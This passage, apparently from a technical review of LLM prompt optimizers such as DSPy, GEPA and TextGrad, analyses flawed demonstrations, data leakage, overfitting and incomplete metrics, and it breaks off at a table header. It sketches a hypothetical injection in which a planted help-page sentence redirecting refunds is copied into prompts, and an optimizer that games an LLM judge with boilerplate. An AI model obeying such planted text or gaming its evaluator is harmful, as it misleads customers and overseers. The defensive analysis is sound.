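MIPROv2 uses its surrogate model to choose its set of examples together with the instruction. Both optimizers compare whole sets by their final scores, so a set with one badly reasoned example can win if the other examples help enough.

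The saved program file is usually readable JSON. For each step, it holds the instructions, the field descriptions and the full text of every demonstration. DSPy's *Saving and loading* says the file also records the model's name and settings, but a more introductory DSPy page says it leaves out the model configuration. A team can check by opening its own file. DSPy omits API keys when it saves but removes server addresses only when it loads, so the file may still reveal an internal address.

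### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A run can pass the metric even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the teacher marks a ticket P1 because the customer wrote in capital letters, while the engineer had marked it P1 because it reports an outage. The metric accepts the run because the labels match, and the prompt now contains an example in which capital letters justify the highest severity.

An invented example shows how common such demonstrations could be. Say that 70% of the teacher's runs reason correctly and answer correctly. The other 30% reason wrongly, but half of those still get the answer right. The metric accepts 85 runs in every 100, and 15 of those 85 contain bad reasoning:

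$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.30\times 0.5}{0.70+0.30\times 0.5}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx 18\%$$

If the optimizer draws eight demonstrations independently from the accepted runs, the probability that at least one is flawed is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.15}{0.85}\right)^{8}\approx 79\%$$

With DSPy's default of four, it is 54%.

These figures depend heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. Flawed reasoning will often produce the right answer when there are only three severity labels, but much less often when the answer is an exact sum of money. If flawed runs were right only 5% of the time, about 2% of accepted runs would be flawed, and the probability for eight demonstrations would fall to 16%.

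Retries increase the risk on hard cases. In DSPy, a developer can allow several attempts at each training item, and the optimizer accepts the first that passes. A teacher that can only guess among three labels passes a third of the time with one attempt and about 70% of the time with three. DSPy's guide advises against more than two or three rounds unless the metric is strict.

Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, the same quantity as the 18% above. It found that both general and mathematical models produced such solutions, on problems from school competitions up to olympiads. Generating many solutions and picking the best with a scoring model did not fix this.

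In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified six types of flawed reasoning in a small Qwen3 model's solutions that still reached the right answer. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. Some solutions relied on coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the right answer simply appeared after confused working, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step.

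Mang and colleagues then tested leading models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the team chose questions likely to provoke the problem, and all four models date from 2025. Still, the results show that a stronger teacher reduces the risk but does not remove it.

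Memorized answers probably explain some of the miracle steps. When the small model had to answer without writing out any steps, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems with other flawed solutions. A company's private tickets are less likely to be in a model's training data, so lucky guesses are probably a bigger concern there than memorized answers.

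Khattab and colleagues print a demonstration with a weak-looking intermediate step. The question is when the first novel in the series behind a *Twilight* guidebook appeared. Although the first search had found an entry on *Twilight*, the second query didn't name the series: "When was the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels published?" Another retrieved entry describes a different series in almost the same words. The program presumably still reached the right answer, since the optimizer kept the run, and the vague query became an example for later searches.

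### Where the copied text comes from

A trace can contain customers' words, retrieved pages and the teacher's output. DSPy's documentation shows how this text gets into a prompt. The harms described here are inferences from that mechanism, not reported incidents.

If the training tickets come from real logs, a demonstration can include a customer's name, address or account details. The optimizer writes these details into the program file, engineers store the file in version control, and the application sends the details to the model provider with every customer's request. The task model might also repeat them to the wrong person. DSPy always leaves API keys out of saved files because, according to its saving guide, including them would be "a credential leak waiting to happen", but the guide describes no similar filter for the text of demonstrations. A variant called KNNFewShot exposes more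 data because it keeps the whole training set available in production and picks the examples closest to each new request.

Retrieved documents can carry hostile text into a prompt. The *Twilight* demonstration includes the encyclopedia entries that the first search returned. Suppose an outsider planted a sentence in a help page telling the assistant to send refund requests to a false address. If the metric scored only the ticket's severity, the run could still pass, and the optimizer would copy the page into the prompt. The sentence would then accompany every request, not just those that retrieved the page, as part of an approved example. It would remain there even if the company cleaned up the page. Khattab and colleagues show that retrieved passages enter demonstrations, but they don't describe such an attack.

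The teacher's provider may also restrict what customers can do with its model's output. A company that uses one provider's large model as the teacher and another's small model in production is copying the first model's answers into the second model's prompts. Whether this is allowed depends on the contract, and DSPy's optimizer guides don't cover it. The question matters more if the company later trains a model on the same runs. Khattab and colleagues did this with open models, training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on runs of Llama 2 programs.

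Deletion requests are hard to carry out once the optimizer has copied a record. A company can delete a customer's ticket from its database and still have the text in the program file, in earlier versions of that file and in backups. The copies are also hard to find. In DSPy, a bootstrapped demonstration contains the inputs and outputs of one step, plus a mark showing that the optimizer generated it, so it doesn't include the ticket's ID number unless that was an input to the step. Removing an example also changes the prompt, so the team has to test it again.

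Demonstrations can also become outdated when a policy changes. A company that shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 will probably update the instruction, but an old example may still show a refund approved on day 20. Facts that can go out of date are easier to find in text that a person has organized. For example, Khattab and colleagues reprint a hand-written prompt for a tax chatbot that explicitly gives the child tax credit for 2022. A demonstration might include only the amount, without the year, in the middle of a calculation.

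### How much demonstrations help

Using instructions alone would avoid these risks, but in 2024 it usually worked less well than including demonstrations, as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared optimized instructions with optimized demonstrations on more than 20 reasoning and language tasks, using a fifth of the data for the search and the rest for testing. The seed instruction was "Let's think step by step." Each prompt with demonstrations had three, taken from the task model's own correct runs as in BootstrapFewShot. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

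| Task model | Instruction | No demonstrations | Random correct runs | Best searched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Seed | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| PaLM 2 | Written by ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Seed | 75.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Written by ProTeGi | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 |

With both models, the seed instruction with well-chosen demonstrations beat an optimized instruction without demonstrations. Combining an optimized instruction with demonstrations gave the best result. Adding the best demonstrations to ProTeGi's instruction gained nine points with PaLM 2 but only four with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the stronger model, which also had less room to improve.

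Wan and colleagues attribute much of the effect to imitation. In a sarcasm-detection task, the best demonstrations gave the answer directly, and the task model did the same even when the prompt told it to work step by step. An outdated demonstration could therefore override a correctly updated instruction. They also noticed that instruction optimizers often add examples to the instruction text, which accounted for part of their gains.

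Wan and colleagues and DSPy disagree about whether optimized demonstrations or optimized instructions generalize better to new cases. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy fell less from validation to test with optimized demonstrations, for every combination of model and task they examined. DSPy's *Optimizers* gives the opposite rule of thumb, without data, that demonstrations tend to overfit and instructions tend to generalize. Both could be right. The test questions in the 2024 study came from the same collections as the validation questions, so the demonstrations always resembled the new cases, whereas DSPy's advice concerns inputs unlike the training examples, which a live product is more likely to receive.

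More recent evidence is less favourable to demonstrations, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly helped them produce the expected format. Examples written by more capable models, including DeepSeek-R1, did not help either, because the task models tended to ignore their content. Weaker models may still benefit. If a strong model ignores the reasoning in its examples, a flawed example probably does little damage, but the team also gains little from including examples.

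The study did not test prompt optimizers or a company's private rules, which would not be in a model's training data. GEPA scores higher on average than MIPROv2, which also suggests that instructions alone can now be enough. But the two optimizers differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of demonstrations.

A team can measure the effect of these examples on its own task with little extra work. DSPy's random search attaches the scores of all candidates, including the three baselines, to the winning program. If the program without demonstrations scores about as well as the winner, the team can leave the demonstrations out. If labelled examples alone do as well, the team doesn't need the generated reasoning.

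### Making demonstrations safer

The metric in BootstrapFewShot receives the trace along with the output, so a team can reject runs with faulty intermediate steps. Khattab and colleagues give an example that accepts an answer only if it also appears in a retrieved passage. This check takes almost no compute, but it would miss a severity label based on capital letters, which a judge might catch. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a judge prompt for auditing a mathematical solution, even when the answer is correct, and finding the earliest flawed step. Guessing and skipped steps count as flaws.

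Such a judge adds at least one model call for every run it checks, and it will miss some flaws. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at detecting them, though newer judges may be better. In the invented example, a judge that caught 80% of the flawed runs and rejected no sound ones would reduce the share of flawed runs among those accepted to 4%. A set of eight demonstrations would still have a 29% chance of including at least one flawed run.

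Human review is more practical here than in most parts of machine learning, because a finished prompt contains perhaps a dozen generated examples. The reviewer must know the subject and check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Source tags make the other risks manageable. If a team records the original ticket, its date, the teacher model, the retrieved documents and the policy in force for each demonstration, it can find every example that a deletion request or a policy change affects, though the tags don't make those examples safe. DSPy copies only a step's inputs and outputs, so the team has to keep the tags in a separate table or write code to attach them.

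Redaction works best before the teacher runs, because the teacher may repeat a customer's name in its query, its reasoning and its answer. Automatic redaction makes mistakes, as Snowflake's optimized function did on the company's own test. If names are replaced with placeholders such as "[NAME]", the task model may copy the placeholders into its replies. Realistic invented names avoid this but take more work, and someone still has to check that the altered ticket makes sense.

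A person can also write the demonstrations from scratch, with invented customers and current policy. This avoids copying logs, retrieved pages or a teacher's output, but it takes an expert's time. It can also be less accurate than bootstrapping, and Khattab and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the loss varies by model. On school mathematics, a GPT-3.5 program scored 72.4% on the test with human-written reasoning and 72.9% with bootstrapped demonstrations. With Llama 2 13B, human-written reasoning scored 34.3% on the development questions and bootstrapped demonstrations scored 43.3%. The comparison favours bootstrapping, because the optimizer searched for a good bootstrapped set but sampled the human examples at random. A team could let the optimizer find which cases help, have an expert rewrite those, and score the prompt again.

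Instruction-only optimization leaves demonstrations out of the finished prompt. GEPA works this way, as does MIPROv2 if the developer sets both demonstration limits to zero. Even then, DSPy's MIPROv2 code collects demonstrations, gives them to the proposer model, and discards them only after the instructions are written. Customer details in the demonstrations can still end up in those instructions, so redaction is still necessary.

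If a team drops demonstrations, reviewers may also have other text to check. According to documentation from the software company LangWatch, instruction optimizers also rewrite the tool descriptions of agents built with DSPy's ReAct module. BootstrapFewShot leaves those descriptions unchanged. Another DSPy optimizer, InferRules, uses the teacher to turn accepted runs into written rules that a person can read and edit. But it adds the rules to a program that already contains the demonstrations, so a team that wants only the rules has to delete the demonstrations and retest the program.

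## Overfitting to the development set

A prompt can score well on the examples that produced it and noticeably worse on the next thousand tickets. The difference is the generalization gap. Write *V* for the development items behind the score and 𝒯′ for the cases that the prompt will meet in service. In the notation used earlier, the gap of a prompt π is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,m)\in V}\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}'}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)\big]$$

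*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap the same way, but with losses instead of scores. A prompt that scores 87% in development and has a five-point gap will average 82% on new cases.

Three faults can widen the gap. The optimizer may write particular development items into the prompt, which doesn't help with other inputs. It may pick a candidate that scored high by luck. Or it may fit the prompt so closely to one kind of input that performance drops on other kinds. An ordinary test set exposes the first two faults but usually misses the third, because its items come from the same collection as the development items.

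### Memorized items

GEPA's fixed instructions to the proposer model call for facts about the task, so some copying from the examples is intended. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured how much the copied material helped. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The metric gives zero for a wrong answer and otherwise a score up to 1 for how well the citations support the claims. GEPA had 24 questions for training and 24 for validation, and the test had 500. All questions based on the same article went into the same set, so a memorized answer could not help on the test.

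The two system prompts grew from about 1,070 words to about 3,610, and nearly half of the final text was an answer key to training questions. The validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, while the test score rose only from 0.702 to 0.781. Memorization does not seem to explain this gap. When Lumer and colleagues ran the prompt on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same articles, the answer key earned no extra reward, even on the questions it answered. Presumably the agent could already find those answers by searching. The optimizer scores whole prompts, so it can keep a useless passage that was added along with a useful rule.

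Memorized text still costs money on every request, and it can expose private data, as when an optimizer at Dropbox copied usernames into a prompt.

A prompt can also fit a few items too closely without quoting them. In *BayesPO* (2026), an optimizer working from six examples added an overly specific length rule to the prompt for the Membership task. The rule probably suited those six, but accuracy on the full test fell from 81% to 49%. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which fell by 55%, more than on two other tasks where test accuracy rose sharply.

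### Lucky winners

Suppose an optimizer produces 20 candidates for the ticket company, each of which would label 80% of all tickets correctly. It scores them on 100 validation tickets. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or four points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner is expected to show about 87.5%. The company sees a gain of seven or eight points over an incumbent that is just as good. With 100 candidates the winner would show about 90%. With 20 candidates and 400 tickets it would show 83.7%.

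The real inflation is smaller because the optimizer scores every candidate on the same tickets, and the candidates tend to fail on the same ones. If the sample happens to contain many easy tickets, all the scores go up together, which doesn't help one candidate beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can create a false winner. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average inflation in this example is

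$$1.87\times 4\times\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \text{ points}.$$

That is 5.3 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 3.3 points for 0.8.

Results from different candidate prompts can be highly correlated. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimized the prompts of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that vote on whether a text supports a claim. Of 120 held-out claims, the agents got 49 wrong under the original prompts and under all seven alternatives. No alternative correctly judged a claim that the best alternative got wrong.

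Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K+\mathbb{E}[c].$$

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates, and *h*² is the share of the variance that reflects real differences. In the example above, *h*² is zero, so the winner's whole lead over the average candidate is luck. If half the variance were real, half the lead would be luck. The last term averages zero on a fresh selection set, but the main term remains because the candidate with the highest score on any set tends to have been lucky.

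Requiring each candidate to beat the incumbent doesn't solve the problem. A candidate that is truly four points worse, measured with a standard error of four points, passes the check about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain averages about two points. An optimizer that tries many bad edits will accept some of them and report each as an improvement.

#### How much of a measured gain is luck

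Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck could produce in real searches. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions placed before the model's input, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. For each search, they subtracted the seed's score from the winner's on each question and shifted the differences to average zero. They then flipped the signs of these differences at random to simulate candidates with no real advantage. They simulated as many candidates as the search had scored, kept the best, and repeated this 20,000 times.

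The table gives the results in points. The final tests had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Search | Validation items | Candidates | Gain from luck: median (95th percentile) | Measured gain | Change on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 (4.6) | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 (9.1) | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 (9.8) | 6.0 | +0.4 |
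| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 (4.9) | 6.0 | +4.4 |

Both MATH-500 searches gained six points on validation, but SkillOpt's gain almost vanished on the test, while most of GEPA's was real. A team looking only at validation scores would have missed the difference. SkillOpt's gain was about what luck produces when an optimizer picks the best of 20 candidates on 50 questions. GEPA had scored only three candidates, on twice as many questions.

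The simulation is a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, when each one builds on its predecessors. A large validation gain doesn't guarantee a higher test score either. With another task model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA validation score by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues had no simulation for that search, and they advise against using simulation as a threshold for accepting prompts.

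Lumer and colleagues also attribute the gap in their research agent's scores to selection on a small, noisy sample. Their published confidence interval for the 500-question test implies that the change in score varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.32. An average over 24 validation questions would then have a standard error of about 0.065, and validation would overstate the gain of the best of six rewrites by about 0.08 if the errors were independent. The difference between the validation gain and the test gain was 0.12. Selection on noisy scores can therefore account for most of the difference, and the remaining 0.04 or so is small enough to be chance as well.

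#### A tie on 24 items

In Ji's study, two optimized prompts got the same score on a small development set, but on held-out items one did better than the original prompt and the other did worse. One search began with the sceptical agent's prompt and another with the domain expert's. Each final version got 16 of 24 development items right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out items, the version that started with the sceptic scored 59.17% and the other scored 50.83%, compared with 53.33% for the original.

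The exact size of this difference is uncertain. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. The better version's lead over the original had a *p*-value of 0.0156, which rises to about 0.11 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of alternatives tested (seven). A second set of 120 items gave a similar lead of five points.

The tie is unsurprising with only 24 validation questions, because each question is worth 4.2 percentage points and an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of ten points. Many development sets are no larger. Lumer and colleagues used 24 questions because published advice on GEPA recommended between 20 and 100 examples.

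#### Why a test set wears out

A fresh test set removes the bias from selection because its items played no part in choosing the prompt. The prompt's score on that set still has a standard error, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high. Splitting the labelled data repeatedly, as in cross-validation, doesn't give the same protection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that a fixed prompt gives the same answers however the data are split, so the original selection still affects the result.

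The protection is lost once the test score influences a choice. Suppose the company dislikes the result, reruns the optimizer, tests each new prompt on the same 100 tickets, and ships the best after five attempts. If all five prompts are truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the winner will score 84.7% on average. Giving the optimizer the test items as feedback is far worse. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), this raised test accuracy from 73.4% to 95.3%.

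### Prompts that fit only one kind of input

A prompt can pass an honest test and still fail when the inputs change. Fu and colleagues call this prompt distributional overfitting. They argue that it comes from long prompts full of narrow rules, and they express the two factors in one measure:

$$\mathcal{I}(p)=|p|_{\text{tok}}\cdot\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big).$$

The first factor is the prompt's length in tokens, and the second depends on the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope is the share of inputs it applies to. For a counting task, an instruction to list every item before adding them up has wide scope, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables has very narrow scope. Fu and colleagues use the measure to explain the problem but don't calculate it, since nobody can measure scope exactly.

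In one set of experiments, the optimizers worked on logic puzzles with three objects, and the final tests used versions with five and seven. Qwen2.5-7B ran the prompts during the search, and GPT-4o wrote the edits. With TextGrad, accuracy on new three-object puzzles rose from 91.0% to 92.2% on one type and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other, so the prompt would have passed a normal test set, made up of the same kind of puzzles used in the search. On seven-object puzzles, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%, while the prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351.

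The seven-object scores come from two other small models, so some of the fall may reflect the change of model rather than the harder puzzle. TextGrad's prompts also transferred well in some cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, they beat a fixed step-by-step prompt by 18 points on one seven-object task. Across all the five- and seven-object tests and all four task models, however, TextGrad and the fixed prompt both averaged about 53%. The search improved performance on the puzzles it used but, on average, gave no gain over the fixed prompt on the harder ones.

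The ticket company might see something similar if it optimized a prompt on tickets from an established product and then used it on tickets from a new one. Rules about which error codes signal an outage would be useless for the new product, but a general rule about how many customers are affected would still work.

SAGE's prompts also grew. On FiNER, a task of classifying financial terms, they reached about 12,000 tokens as the agents kept adding rules for telling similar terms apart, while the prompts from the two simpler strategies stayed near 3,000. SAGE had the highest training accuracy of the three but not the highest test accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this poor transfer to the accumulated rules. It occurred even though the search had a fairly large set of examples, with 1,000 for training and 500 for validation.

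On the test, SAGE finished only one point, or about four items, behind the best of the simpler strategies, and both clearly beat the unoptimized prompt. The extra 9,000 tokens brought no measurable gain but did little visible harm on test items from the same source. Zhu and colleagues did not test the prompt on a different kind of financial text, where narrow rules would be more likely to cause trouble.

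### When a small set is enough

Many teams have optimized prompts on a few dozen examples and found that they work. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, offer a mathematical explanation. They build on PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how far a chosen rule's true error can exceed its error on a sample. For a single prompt π and *n* examples, a standard form of the bound is

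$$R(\pi)\le \hat{R}(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\pi)+\ln (n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*R* is the true error rate and *R̂* is the measured one. *P*(π) is the probability that a language model assigned to the prompt's text in advance, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The reasoning is similar to that for the 20 candidates. Only a limited number of prompts can have a high probability, so a search among them has limited chances to find one that scores well by luck. A short, natural prompt therefore gets a tighter bound than a long, unusual one.

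Madras and colleagues make *P*(π) larger by first giving the language model a short description of the task, or a text developed from earlier prompts. They tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset of online comments labelled as hate speech or not, using between 150 and 300 examples. The optimizer tried to minimize the bound instead of the measured error. With the task description, it chose the prompt "Is this hate speech?" The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8% for that prompt, and its test error rate was 11.2%.

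The guarantee is too loose to use for a release decision, since random guessing between two labels would be wrong half the time. It is still informative, unlike many earlier bounds, which were often above 100% with so few examples. The search also produced a longer prompt, optimized only for accuracy, that had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). This pattern is consistent with overfitting, although the confidence intervals for all the test results overlap.

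The mathematics assumes that the examples are drawn independently and at random from the population that the prompt will serve. Production sets often break this assumption. A team may fill its set with complaints and known failures because they are informative. Several examples may also share a cause, and 30 tickets about one outage are not 30 independent cases. Traffic also changes after the team collects its data. If the team uses some of its examples to develop the advance text, only the remaining ones count toward the bound.

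The chosen prompt must also be short or highly predictable, and few optimized prompts are. The urgency rubric in DSPy's tutorial, for example, is roughly 400 tokens long. Assume that each token of a 400-token instruction adds one unit to −ln *P*(π), which is generous because the prompts in the hate-speech study added more per token. With 300 examples and 90% confidence, the bound would allow the true error to exceed the measured error by 82 percentage points. The company would need about 20,000 examples to reduce this to ten points. Long prompts may still generalize, but this theory can't explain why.

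Practical results are mixed. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes an automated loop that refined three prompts on 150 clinical notes. Agreement between the prompts' outputs was almost the same on 150 held-out notes, and only slightly lower on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. The setup is close to a production setting, but outputs that agree can still be wrong.

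By contrast, *MAGE* (2026) reports that the prompts GEPA produced from 30 training examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt, and attributes the drop to overfitting. The 28-point drop could also have another cause, such as answers in a format the grader rejects, and the test had only 50 questions. A small set is probably more likely to be enough when the prompt needs only a general hint than when it has to state a company's own rules.

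### Remedies

Length limits are easy to apply, and they stop the kind of prompt growth that SAGE showed on FiNER. But length and overfitting don't always go together. On AppWorld, SAGE's prompts were the shortest of the three strategies, at about 1,500 tokens, and also had the highest training accuracy. A limit can also make the optimizer drop a definition that the task needs.

Fu and colleagues compared a length penalty with several alternatives. The table shows their results, averaged over the five- and seven-object puzzles and four task models.

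| Method | Accuracy on harder puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed step-by-step prompt | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 53.2 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 55.5 |
| TextGrad with eight rewrites to choose from at each step | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 60.2 |

The penalty helped a little. Letting TextGrad choose among more rewrites helped more, even though the choice took no account of length.

**Regularized edits.** Regularization means discouraging complexity during the search. To do this, TextReg has a language model sort each piece of feedback into general rules, patches for single cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also counts how often the same rule comes up, since a recurring correction is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower. If so, it asks for a shorter or more general wording, but corrections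 the task needs take priority.

This produced the best average in the table for a modest extra cost of $0.98 per run instead of $0.63. Each run made 174 calls to the stronger model instead of 84. Accuracy on new three-object puzzles was about two points lower than with TextGrad, so a team that expects its traffic to stay the same might reasonably prefer TextGrad. The main evidence also comes from small models and puzzles with clear rules. On support tickets, the filter could treat an essential rule as a patch. If only one ticket in the batch mentions a gas leak, the correction looks as narrow as the one about tomatoes.

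A person can make a similar edit after the search by deleting the answer key, keeping the general rules and testing the shorter prompt. In the research-agent study, a hand-written prompt containing the general rules that GEPA had found reproduced most of the gain.

**Early stopping.** More rounds of optimization can undo earlier progress. In *STEVE* (2026), one round on failed cases clearly improved the prompt, but repeated rounds on hard cases eventually made it worse on simpler ones. To prevent this, *STEVE* uses a gate that rejects candidates that regress. On AppWorld, Zhu and colleagues found that the genetic strategy's validation accuracy fell sharply in later rounds while its training accuracy kept rising. They kept the prompt from the round with the best validation score, and it got the highest test score of any method.

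Early stopping takes almost no extra work if the optimizer saves every candidate. But choosing the best round means selecting on noisy scores once more, and with only 57 validation tasks in AppWorld, the best-scoring round may have been partly lucky. Zhu and colleagues later lowered the gains they had measured with live users to correct for the same kind of luck.

**Larger validation sets** directly reduce the risk of picking a lucky winner, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many items. In Giummarra and colleagues' runs, the score difference between winner and seed had a standard deviation of about 0.18 to 0.32 per question. At 0.24, the standard error of the average gain is 4.9 points with 24 items, 2.4 with 100 and 1.4 with 300. Scoring 20 candidates on 300 items takes 6,000 runs, so a team might search on a smaller set and score only the best three or four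 on fresh items. It would still need an untouched test set for the final choice.

Scoring the same items repeatedly does little to reduce overfitting. When Lumer and colleagues averaged three scores for each run, the gain on new topics did not increase. The type of feedback mattered more, and when the proposer model received one overall score instead of a comment on each fault, the optimized prompts did worse than the seed prompt on new topics.

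To detect a prompt that suits only one kind of item, the company needs a second test set that differs from the first in the way future traffic might, for example with tickets from a later month or from a product the optimizer never saw. More items of the same kind won't reveal the problem. The company should also keep all tickets from one customer or one outage in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did with questions from the same article. A random split would put near-copies in both sets, so memorized details would raise the test score.

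## Requirements the metric does not score

A test on a later month's tickets can reveal overfitting but not a faulty metric, because the same metric scores those tickets. Suppose the ticket prompt must return a severity label and name the help page that supports it, but the metric checks only the label. A new prompt could label future tickets as accurately as it labeled the test tickets and still name the wrong page every time.

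The generalization gap compares one metric on two sets of cases. A faulty metric shows up only when two measures are compared on the same cases. Let ν be an ideal score that covers everything the company wants from an output. The difference between the metric and this ideal score is

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}'}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)-\nu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)\big].$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a difference of this kind to compare ways of optimizing a language model. More development items reduce the generalization gap but don't reduce *g*. If *g* is constant, the metric still ranks prompts correctly, even if it scores every output ten points too high. The ranking can be wrong when *g* is larger for the prompts that the optimizer favours.

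A metric can omit a requirement or measure it badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example of bad measurement in a production system that reviews contracts and compliance documents. An LLM judge scored the system's explanations of its findings. The optimizer wrote an instruction to open every explanation with boilerplate full of terms that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The higher pass rate would presumably carry over to new documents.

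Omitted requirements are the more common worry, because a prompt usually states several rules and the metric usually checks one.

### The argument that unscored requirements erode

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values, but the optimizer's score depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value.

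To prove this, suppose an unscored attribute were still above its minimum at the end of the search. The optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the search would not have converged.

Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of all four, but the score counts only ad revenue and quality of engagement. The sum of the four attributes' squares may not exceed 100. The values below are invented, and the minimum for each attribute is zero.

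| State of the feed | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total value peaks on the way and ends below where it began.

The argument applies to prompts only if the metric leaves out something that matters, the scored and unscored requirements compete for something limited, and the search continues until no further gain is possible.

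Metrics are incomplete. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this can leave omitted qualities under-optimized without any attempt to game the score. But a quality that nobody tries to improve may stay the same rather than get worse.

It is less certain that requirements compete with each other. A prompt that makes the model read the context more carefully could improve both its answers and its citations, and a one-sentence seed prompt leaves room to improve many things at once. But some requirements do compete. Reasoning tokens count toward the maximum output length, so longer reasoning leaves fewer tokens for the answer. A response that must be only a data record can't also contain an explanation.

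The theorem assumes complete optimization, but prompt optimizers typically try at most a few dozen of an enormous number of possible texts. It is therefore a poor guide to how far compliance with an unscored requirement will fall. A short search can still do damage, though. Wahi points out that limiting the size of an edit doesn't limit the change in behaviour, because one added line can alter the output a great deal. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a proxy may also track the goal well under weak optimization and fail once the search leaves the range of typical outputs.

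Even strong optimization is not necessarily harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that increasingly extreme selection on a proxy stays useful if very large values are more common in the goal than in the proxy's error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. Erosion is therefore possible in theory but not inevitable, and experiments are needed to show whether real optimizers cause it.

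### A preregistered test

Han and Kim's *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (October 2026) reported an experiment designed to answer the question in its title. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. They recorded the plan as a tagged version in their own code repository, which is weaker protection than an outside registry.

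The study ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three public tasks: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable) and IFEval (following instructions that code can verify). Each optimizer could change only the instruction text and received only the target metric. For the two question-answering tasks, the metric was exact match, which requires the answer to be the same string as the reference. The initial prompt for these tasks also stated four requirements that the metric did not score. Ordinary code checked each requirement, without a human or model judge.

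| Requirement | What the prompt asked for | What the check accepted |
|---|---|---|
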